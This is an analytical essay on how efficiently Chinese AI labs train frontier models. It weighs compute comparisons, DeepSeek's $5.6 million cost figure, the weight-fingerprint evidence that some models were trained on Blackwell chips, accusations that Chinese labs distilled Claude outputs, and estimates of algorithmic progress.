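How efficient the Chinese labs look depends on which models are compared. Grok 3 took about a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and scored two points higher, a difference within the uncertainty of the scores. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5, used about a sixteenth of the compute and scored five points lower. American labs differ from each other nearly as much. If the speculative estimates are right, xAI used almost eight times as much compute on Grok 4 as OpenAI did on GPT-5 and got a lower score.

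OpenAI has also trained a model with as little compute as the Chinese labs use. Its gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, took about as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking. The Alibaba model scored almost six points higher, which is some evidence of a Chinese advantage at this scale, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap slightly. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI had stronger models that it did not offer for download.

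None of this supports a statement like "Chinese labs are 16 times as efficient". Each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the one before, so a developer at the frontier uses a lot of compute to gain the last few points. A lab that stops a little short of the frontier uses far less compute and scores only slightly lower, whatever its methods.

No comparable public estimate appears to exist for the closed American models of 2026, and what circulates is mostly talk about their size. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (July 2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has ten trillion parameters and puts GPT-5.6 at around three trillion, close to K3's 2.8 trillion. Even if these numbers are right, the active parameters and token count can't be worked out from total parameters. Nobody outside the companies can say how many times less compute K3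 or V4-Pro used than the American models they competed with.

### V4.1-Flash against V4-Pro

Comparing two models from the same lab avoids some of these problems. By the six-FLOP rule, DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 2.2 times as much pre-training compute as V4.1-Flash, which came out about five months later. If their base models, the versions that come out of pre-training, are equally good, then in those five months DeepSeek more than halved the compute it needed for a model of that quality.

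V4-Pro's base model is slightly better than V4.1-Flash's, scoring higher on 12 of the 16 text benchmarks reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The largest gap is on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, where V4-Pro answers 55.2% of questions correctly and V4.1-Flash 42.3%. V4-Pro also leads on long documents and competition mathematics. V4.1-Flash leads on two programming tests, by 1.4 points on BigCodeBench and 2.6 on HumanEval, and by less than a point on school arithmetic and on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test.

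DeepSeek bases its case for parity partly on a different test, of how well each model predicts text from the company's own documents, private code and academic material, which neither model should have seen in training. V4.1-Flash did best on every set, by 5 to 10%. The test guards against rewarding a model that has memorised public benchmarks, but only DeepSeek can check the results, and text from DeepSeek's daily work may resemble the newer data it collected for V4.1-Flash.

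Much of the gain may come from that data. DeepSeek's engineers filtered out text written by weaker models and poor machine translations, added recent code, and tested data mixtures in a series of smaller runs before the main one. Better data counts towards algorithmic efficiency, but a rival can't copy it by reading about a model's design. The smaller runs also used compute that the 2.2 figure doesn't include.

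The rule adds more uncertainty because it leaves out some of each model's training. About an eighth of V4.1-Flash's tokens came from mixed text and images, and DeepSeek trained the part of the model that reads images separately on some 47 billion image-text pairs. The rule doesn't count that separate training, so it understates V4.1-Flash's compute. It also understates V4-Pro's compute, because it leaves out an early period of training with full attention, which V4.1-Flash skipped. A fair reading is that V4.1-Flash used about half as much compute as V4-Pro, though it has somewhat less knowledge.

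### The $5.6 million figure

The best-known number about Chinese efficiency is the $5.576 million training cost that DeepSeek gave for V3 in its December 2024 technical report. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and used 2.788 million chip hours, including a small amount for post-training. The cost assumes a rent of $2 per chip hour. With all the chips running, the hours add up to about 57 days.

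The $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes earlier research and the experiments on designs, algorithms and data that led to V3. The figure also leaves out salaries and prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour, though buying 2,048 of them costs far more than renting them for eight weeks. Many commentators compare the $5.6 million with the total budgets of American labs, which include all of these costs.

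DeepSeek has not published what it spent on research, but two of its Chinese competitors had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these disclosures to estimate how much of the spending went to final runs. They divided the compute estimate for each released model by what an H800 delivers per hour in practice, then multiplied the hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. Because models are released some time after the money is spent, they matched each period's spending with models released up to a quarter later.

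| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only estimate that its training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because it excludes the cost of their final training runs while still counting their research costs in the total.

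If V3's final run took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at these companies, the total would have been between $25 million and $58 million. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek's share could be different, but it shows roughly how much the famous figure leaves out. The total would still be at most a hundredth of what OpenAI spent in 2024.

The shares are of spending, which is a poor guide to FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a big run, because researchers wait between jobs, fix errors and restart failed jobs. Experiments therefore probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

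Because most of a lab's compute goes to research rather than final training runs, a cap on the FLOP of a single run would leave most of it untouched. Denain and Wu also point out that a lab that already knows which recipe works could repeat a rival's result with a fraction of the rival's compute. For this reason, they expected companies behind the frontier to use a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not, but they consider three companies too few to settle the question.

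### Allegations about Blackwell chips

The Chinese labs' hardware also affects how much of their success can be credited to better methods. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips, and Moonshot said the same of K2. The H800 is part of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which also includes the H100 and H200. Exporting chips from the newer Blackwell generation to China requires a US licence, and no one has reported one for any of these labs.

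In December 2025 the technology news outlet The Information, citing six unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, dealers had the servers legally installed and tested in Southeast Asian data centres, then took them apart, moved them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia said that it had no evidence of such a scheme but that it follows up on any report of smuggling.

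A senior US official repeated the claim in February 2026, shortly before V4 came out, and said the chips were in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips from the model, but would not say how the government knew about them. Citizen Digital's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment and Nvidia declined to comment.

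In July, after Moonshot released K3, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios cited US intelligence in saying that the company had used banned Nvidia chips, according to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) summarises the government's account that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds. Neither the officials nor the press published technical evidence.

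### Traces of the chips in the models' weights

Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published his report *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* on 12 November 2026. Its technical evidence comes only from the weights (parameter values) that the Chinese labs had published.

Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. A generator calculates them from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. PyTorch, the software that most labs use, splits this job among thousands of parallel workers on the chip, and the number of workers depends on how many processor cores the chip has. The split determines where each number ends up in the model. Kasanmascheff gives an example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell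 Chips*. With 48 workers, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40, the same numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*, Hopper chips have 132 of these cores, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 depending on the model. Each core runs up to 2,048 workers, so a large job has about 270,000 workers on a Hopper chip and about 303,000 or 311,000 on a Blackwell. The same seed leaves a different arrangement on each type of chip.

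Training changes most of the starting values beyond recognition, but some survive, especially in the rows of weights for words and symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue's team searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for ones that reproduce the surviving values. With so many attempts, some will match fairly well by luck. The team calculated that the best lucky match should be about 8 standard deviations above chance. For the six models it linked to Blackwell chips, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

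The team also ran the software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows matched closely, and training had partly altered the remaining 8, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). An H100 reproduced none. For the older V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. For K3, a rented GB200 matched all 13 surviving rows.

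DePue's team then tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer each time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which Nvidia reported training partly on the GB200.

Six Chinese models released since April 2026 match Blackwell. The team estimated chip numbers for five of them, leaving out Moonshot's K3.1-Pro because it shares K3's seed and may be K3 with more post-training.

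| Model | Matching chips | Chips needed, best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

These numbers come from the same six-FLOP rule rather than from the weights. The team divided each model's training compute by what one Blackwell chip delivers over the run at 35% of peak, assuming that most runs lasted two to three months. A six-month run would have needed far fewer chips. For V3, the same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The K3 estimate must rest on an assumed token count.

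Press reports give higher numbers than the table, such as 4,500 chips for K3 and about 12,000 for all five runs. The table's best estimates add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. Unemployment Labs revised its report, which probably explains the difference. According to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), Unemployment Labs has little confidence in the chip estimates because it can't confirm the assumptions behind them from the models' weights.

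The match is much stronger evidence than the estimates, but it only identifies the chip that created the starting values. A lab could create them on one machine and train on another. Most of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code dates from the Hopper era, but a small part matches the B200 or B300, so a single model can carry traces of both generations. AMD's MI300X can also produce a Blackwell arrangement with about half of its cores switched off. The team ruled this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the others. The MI300X also needs a US licence.

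The method also can't show where the chips were, who owned them, or whether anyone broke the law. Chinese firms could apparently rent Blackwells abroad legally while these models were in training. Tom's Hardware still knew of no ban in mid-November, the same month as the new US rule on rented chips.

Outside checks have been limited. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the results, but he does not name them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that by mid-November the public code came with data for only five sets of weights, without V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. None of the four Chinese companies seems to have replied to the study, since The Vanguard USA found no comment from them in the coverage it reviewed.

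### What the chips change about the efficiency claims

If the labs did train on Blackwells, their models still took the same number of FLOP. The six-FLOP rule bases its estimates on the model and its data, so V4.1-Flash's advantage over V4-Pro, for example, would stand. The finding weakens the claim that Chinese labs reached the frontier with old or deliberately slowed chips. A B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s, so a lab with 2,000 B200s has the equivalent of 4,600 H100s, and a count that didn't distinguish the two chips would miss more than half of the lab's capacity.

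Some labs did not need the newer chips. The latest models that the team could read from Alibaba, Z.ai (Zhipu), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and the team found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model.

Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes, as a best guess, that Chinese labs often use Chinese-made chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. Z.ai is a partial exception because it trained its image model, GLM-Image, on domestic chips from start to finish. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found Huawei Ascend chips mentioned in the published training documents of only one notable lab, Z.ai, though other labs may use them without saying so.

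Even the larger chip estimates are a small share of China's total. The 2,500 Blackwells estimated for V4-Pro equal about 5,800 H100s, at 2.3 H100s each, or 0.2% of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for the country in April 2026. The top of K3's range, 8,000 chips, would be under 1%. The national stock did not limit the size of these final runs, which more likely depended on how many good chips one company could gather in one place and how many it could spare from experiments and customers.

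### How far behind the models are

The usual measure of relative capability is lag, the time since American models reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Kimi K2 Thinking is typical. Its score of 145.1 in November 2025 falls between those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March (144.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April (146.8), which puts it about seven months behind. It used a small fraction of GPT-5's compute.

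DeepSeek's own assessment of V4-Pro is slightly more favorable. On standard reasoning benchmarks, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell just short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek concluded from this that it trailed the frontier by about three to six months.

K3's estimated lag depends on the measure. The firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world on its release, using an index that gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. scaling01 calculates that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index. On a preliminary ECI score that scaling01 computed from the first available benchmarks, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months when measured between long-run trend lines. The 80,000 Hours figure of six and a half months is close to the last estimate. K3 did worst in advanced mathematics, where it scored below GPT-5.2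 Pro, a model seven months older.

The ECI is the better guide to general capability because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and does not depend on hand-chosen weights. The Artificial Analysis index mostly covers skills that customers pay for, which labs have a strong incentive to train for.

Measuring how long ago American models reached a Chinese model's score can also hide how long Chinese labs will take to match the newest American model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its estimated ECI score was 161. Three months later, K3's preliminary score was 155.5. Extrapolating the trend for Chinese models, scaling01 expects one to reach 161 around March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Both measures use release dates, but American labs sometimes hold models back. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview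 from late February, six weeks before the announcement, so the lag behind American labs' best models was longer than the lag behind their released ones.

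## How much of the saving came from copying stronger models

A lab several months behind the frontier can learn from the models ahead of it through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Labs routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is over whether Chinese labs did it with American models without permission and, if so, how much compute it saved them. If copying accounts for much of their efficiency, that efficiency depends on others continuing to build better models.

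### Why learning from a stronger model is cheap

In its simplest form, distillation has four steps:

1. The lab collects tasks, such as programming problems.
2. It gives them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in pre-training.

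Most of the saving comes from the second step. If an untrained model solves a hard problem once in 50 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, it generates 500,000 tokens on average to find one solution. A teacher that has learned to solve such problems might succeed four times out of five, so it needs only 12,500 tokens per solution. The teacher's developer has already run the failed attempts and the experiments that showed which tasks and scoring rules worked. When the teacher belongs to a rival, the rival's chips generate the 12,500 tokens too, so counting the student lab's chips leaves out that compute.

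Training on a stronger model's answers adds little compute. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that the answers Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly took from Anthropic's Claude models by February 2026 totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Moonshot pre-trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so even 400 billion more would have added less than 3% to its pre-training compute.

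In a newer variant, the student tries each task first and the teacher grades the attempt. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that a Qwen3 model trained this way scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 55.0% when it copied finished answers. The newer method took about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning needed.

### Whose model is the teacher?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation authorised when it happens within a company or under a licence that permits it. DeepSeek did this in V4's post-training by distilling several of its own specialist models into one. American labs also make their smaller, cheaper models by distilling their own models.

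Whose model a lab distils matters for counting compute. If the lab distils its own model, an inspector who added up all of the lab's compute would include what it used to train the teacher. If it distils a rival's model, the rival used most of the compute, and the inspector's total would leave that out. The student would then look very efficient.

Unauthorised distillation breaks the American companies' terms of service, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Whether it is also theft is disputed. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several experts called the accusations political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

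### The accusations

Soon after R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' hidden reasoning. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models and found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

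Anthropic published its first numbers the same month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and a response, to three Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Lambert thinks DeepSeek had too few exchanges to make a noticeable difference to V4.

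The numbers then grew quickly. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
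| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million, which Reuters rounded to "nearly 200 million" in a November story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. We can't simply add this total to the earlier ones, because the June accusation covers some of the same weeks. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of secretly running a service that resells access to American models, but gave no counts for either.

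US agencies and OpenAI have made similar claims. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that two days before Anthropic's September report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to the US broadcaster VOA.

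At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 190 million exchanges would total 1.9 to 4.8 trillion tokens. That is more than ten times his February estimate and equal to 6 to 14% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. The amount that went into training must be smaller, since the labs also used Claude for other work. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of some answers.

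Outsiders cannot check these counts. Anthropic competes with the accused labs and supports export controls, and it argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are. But it has direct access to the account data, and it says that in some cases other companies saw the same operators on their own platforms. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

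Even if the counts are right, they measure only how much the labs queried Claude, not how much their models improved. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely. In September Anthropic said distillation had produced significant gains in coding and agent tasks in its own research, from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, but it didn't publish the figures.

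### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude?

The most specific accusation came on 22 July 2026, days after Moonshot released K3, when Michael Kratsios wrote that the company had developed K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, the strongest Claude model open to the public. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that he accepted distillation as a way to make smaller models but objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". In the same post, he claimed that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. He published no evidence for either claim, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

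A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* dates Fable's release to June, which would give Moonshot a few more weeks. That is still too little time to pre-train a model of K3's size, but enough to use some of Fable's answers in post-training. Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to the architecture.

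Anthropic's September account supports only part of the White House claim. Anthropic reported that Moonshot made over 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, when K3 was nearing release. But the customer requests Moonshot passed on went mostly to Opus, an older line of models, and the only attempt to copy Fable that Anthropic describes was by Z.ai, which gave up. If K3 learned from Claude, it more likely learned from Opus than from Fable.

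Moonshot's answer doesn't rule this out. The 2.5-fold gain the company reported for K3 probably comes from pre-training curves, and distillation mostly affects post-training. So K3's lower loss could come from its architecture, and some of its coding and agent skills from Claude. Its results fit that pattern, since it came closer to the American models on the index weighted towards coding and agent tasks than on the broader one. But the results would look much the same if Moonshot had put most of its own effort into the skills customers pay for.

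K3's claims to be Claude attracted the most attention, but they are weaker evidence of copying than they seem. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that when K3 was asked who it was, with no other instructions, it answered "Claude" in four of ten tries on 17 July. Three days later it did so in none of 40, probably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers. K3 also didn't sound much like Claude. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 88% of its answers with a phrase such as "I want to be direct with you", compared with 11% for K3. The paper describes the results as suggestive, but not as proof of distillation.

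In another experiment, reported in *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 answered 1,000 everyday questions, and the researchers dropped every answer that mentioned a model or a company. Open models trained on the remaining answers often started to identify as GPT or Claude. A lab could therefore remove the teacher's name from its data and still end up with a model that identifies as the teacher. But the internet also contains a lot of text written by Claude, and any model trained on it could pick up the same habit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese what model it is.

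### What experiments say about the saving

No published experiment seems to have compared frontier-sized models trained with and without a rival's outputs. Most measurements come from much smaller models, and their results conflict.

Copying stronger models helps weak models most. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on reasoning written by three commercial American models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model solved 0.76% before training, 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55% after training on the reasoning. The reasoning helped far less on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The model solved 11.25% of those after training on questions and answers alone, and 12.09 to 16.33% after training on the reasoning, depending on which model wrote it.

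A model that is already good may gain nothing from training on a stronger model's outputs. *DistillGuard* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outputs of a larger Qwen model. Its score on 500 MATH problems went from 68.4% to 67.8%, and its score on a programming test fell by three points. When it was trained on answers without the reasoning, its MATH score dropped to 31.4%. The larger model was only twice the size and came from the same family, so these results don't show what a 7-billion-parameter model could learn from Claude.

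Distillation takes more compute per example when the training data includes written-out reasoning, which is 5 to 20 times as long as an ordinary answer, according to *Scale or Reason?* (2025). The study found that, at equal compute, larger models trained on ordinary answers matched or outperformed small models trained on reasoning in most configurations. Reasoning data became competitive only for models of 7 billion parameters or more, and mainly on open-ended tasks.

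Chinese frontier models are hundreds of times larger than these students, which makes the results a poor guide to what K3 or Qwen gained. A rough calculation may tell us more. Epoch AI's estimates imply that post-training took about 0.6 × 10²⁴ of the 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP behind DeepSeek's R1, and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ of the 4.2 × 10²⁴ behind Kimi K2 Thinking. Suppose that both labs copied from stronger models and would otherwise have needed three times as much post-training:

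R1: 3.4 × 10²⁴ + 3 × 0.6 × 10²⁴ = 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (30% more)

K2 Thinking: 3.0 × 10²⁴ + 3 × 1.2 × 10²⁴ = 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (57% more)

The factor of three is an assumption, though a generous one, and even with it K2 Thinking would have used a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Copying in post-training can't explain most of a gap that large. Mixture of experts and the other methods that reduce pre-training compute don't depend on copying a stronger model, and neither does a decision to stop a little short of the frontier.

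The calculation covers only final training runs. Copying probably saves more compute in research, because a lab that can see good answers needs fewer experiments. Distillation also saves time, which matters a great deal when labs are competing over leads of months. Nobody has published a measurement of either saving.

Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor even in post-training. He points out that researchers have often found that a teacher's outputs make the student worse, and that working out how to use them is itself a research problem. He also argues that large-scale reinforcement learning limits what a lab can copy, because the model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute. Peter Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, is more worried about the practice but also calls the size of the gain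 "unclear and disputed".

Lambert does see one clear benefit of distillation for a lab with few chips. If the lab has more money than it can spend on chips, paying for access to a rival's model is one of the few ways to get more compute. In that sense, distillation is similar to renting chips abroad.

### Z.ai's late model

If Chinese labs depend on distilling American models, they should slow down when they lose access to them. There were signs of this in late 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards. Z.ai did not release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November as planned, and Reuters reported that one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay "partly" on the safeguards. Another person said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google and Meta models instead.

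The sources are anonymous, and "partly" allows for other causes. GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had not finished training, has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's previous releases. A model of that size is harder to train and needs more chips, whether or not the lab can learn from a stronger model. The new US rule on rented chips took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of a delay that had already begun, but the same source expected the rule to push the release into 2027. People close to a lab may also prefer to blame a late model on American restrictions rather than on the lab's own mistakes.

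The delay also doesn't quite match what analysts expected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards would mainly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagships, while limits on computing power would affect the large pre-training runs. But Z.ai released its smaller update, GLM-5.4, that same month, while its flagship was late. A shortage of chips or trouble with a very large training run would explain this at least as well as a shortage of stronger models' answers to copy.

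The report is therefore moderate evidence that at least two labs relied on American models' outputs enough for losing them to matter. It provides little evidence of how much compute they saved. It also shows that a lab can replace one teacher model with another, so a safeguard at one or two companies only makes copying harder unless the other companies with strong models adopt it too.

### Copying under a compute cap

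If an agreement stopped all countries from training models stronger than today's best, copying existing models would still help lagging countries catch up. Nobody can recall open-weight models such as K3 or gpt-oss-120b once people have downloaded them. American companies could close off access to their other models, but labs in the lagging countries would keep the answers they had already collected.

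The saving would shrink as China got closer to the frontier. Lambert notes that answers from Claude were valuable in early 2026 because few other models were as good at agent tasks, while many models could already serve as teachers for mathematics. Once a lab's own models match the best ones it can access, it gains little from training on their answers. A student model can still sometimes overtake its teacher. Lambert believes Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model once led its larger Opus partly because the company had distilled it so well. But to go far beyond the frontier, a lab would have to do the search itself.

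If a state breaks the agreement to build something stronger than any model it can learn from, it would need more compute than today's ratio of Chinese to American training compute suggests, because that ratio partly reflects answers that American labs had already used compute to find. The same would be true if the strongest models existed but remained private. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use.

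A cap would not stop a lab from distilling its own models. A state could train one large model up to the limit, use it to train many smaller, cheaper ones, and get the whole saving without any rival's help.

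## Whether an efficiency gain helps one country or both

Copying explains only part of the compute Chinese labs save. The rest comes from better methods and data, and two countries can use the same method at once, which they can't do with a chip. In the example of Country A and Country B, B's saving stopped narrowing the gap once A adopted the same method. How much such gains matter depends on how fast they arrive and how long only one country has them.

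### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. They have to infer this factor from models that labs trained for other reasons, because nobody retrains the same model every year to see how much less compute it takes.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same collections of text. They started from a known formula for a model's loss:

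loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The model assumes that better methods make parameters and tokens count for more, by a fixed percentage each year. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which is a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three.

Loss on a standard text is a narrow measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, using the method behind the ECI. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

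C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, an average of 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share methods and data and differ mainly in compute. Among the strongest models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

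The highest estimate came out in December 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a score on the Artificial Analysis index, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line to those models' compute and release dates. Repeating this for scores five points apart gave a median 16-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score, and a weighted average of 57-fold.

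Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates of efficiency gains and gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all training, including post-training.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss after pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of the strongest models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
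| Epoch AI | Best guess from all estimates | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 times | 2 to 200 |

The range in the last row is for the MIRI researcher's forecast for the following year, which is 20 times. The low estimates have some outside support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about four times a year in 2025, and that a separate study of open models' prices found about three.

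The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The figure of three excludes post-training, which produced most of the improvement in reasoning models. The MIRI figure includes post-training, along with any compute saved by training on a stronger model's outputs.

The estimates also depend heavily on which capability level the researchers choose. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives an extreme case. For image classifiers that were right 60% of the time, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months, about a threefold drop per year. At 88%, close to the best available, it halved every three weeks, which would be about a 250,000-fold drop per year. The first model to reach a hard target often uses a huge amount of compute, which makes the next few look far more efficient.

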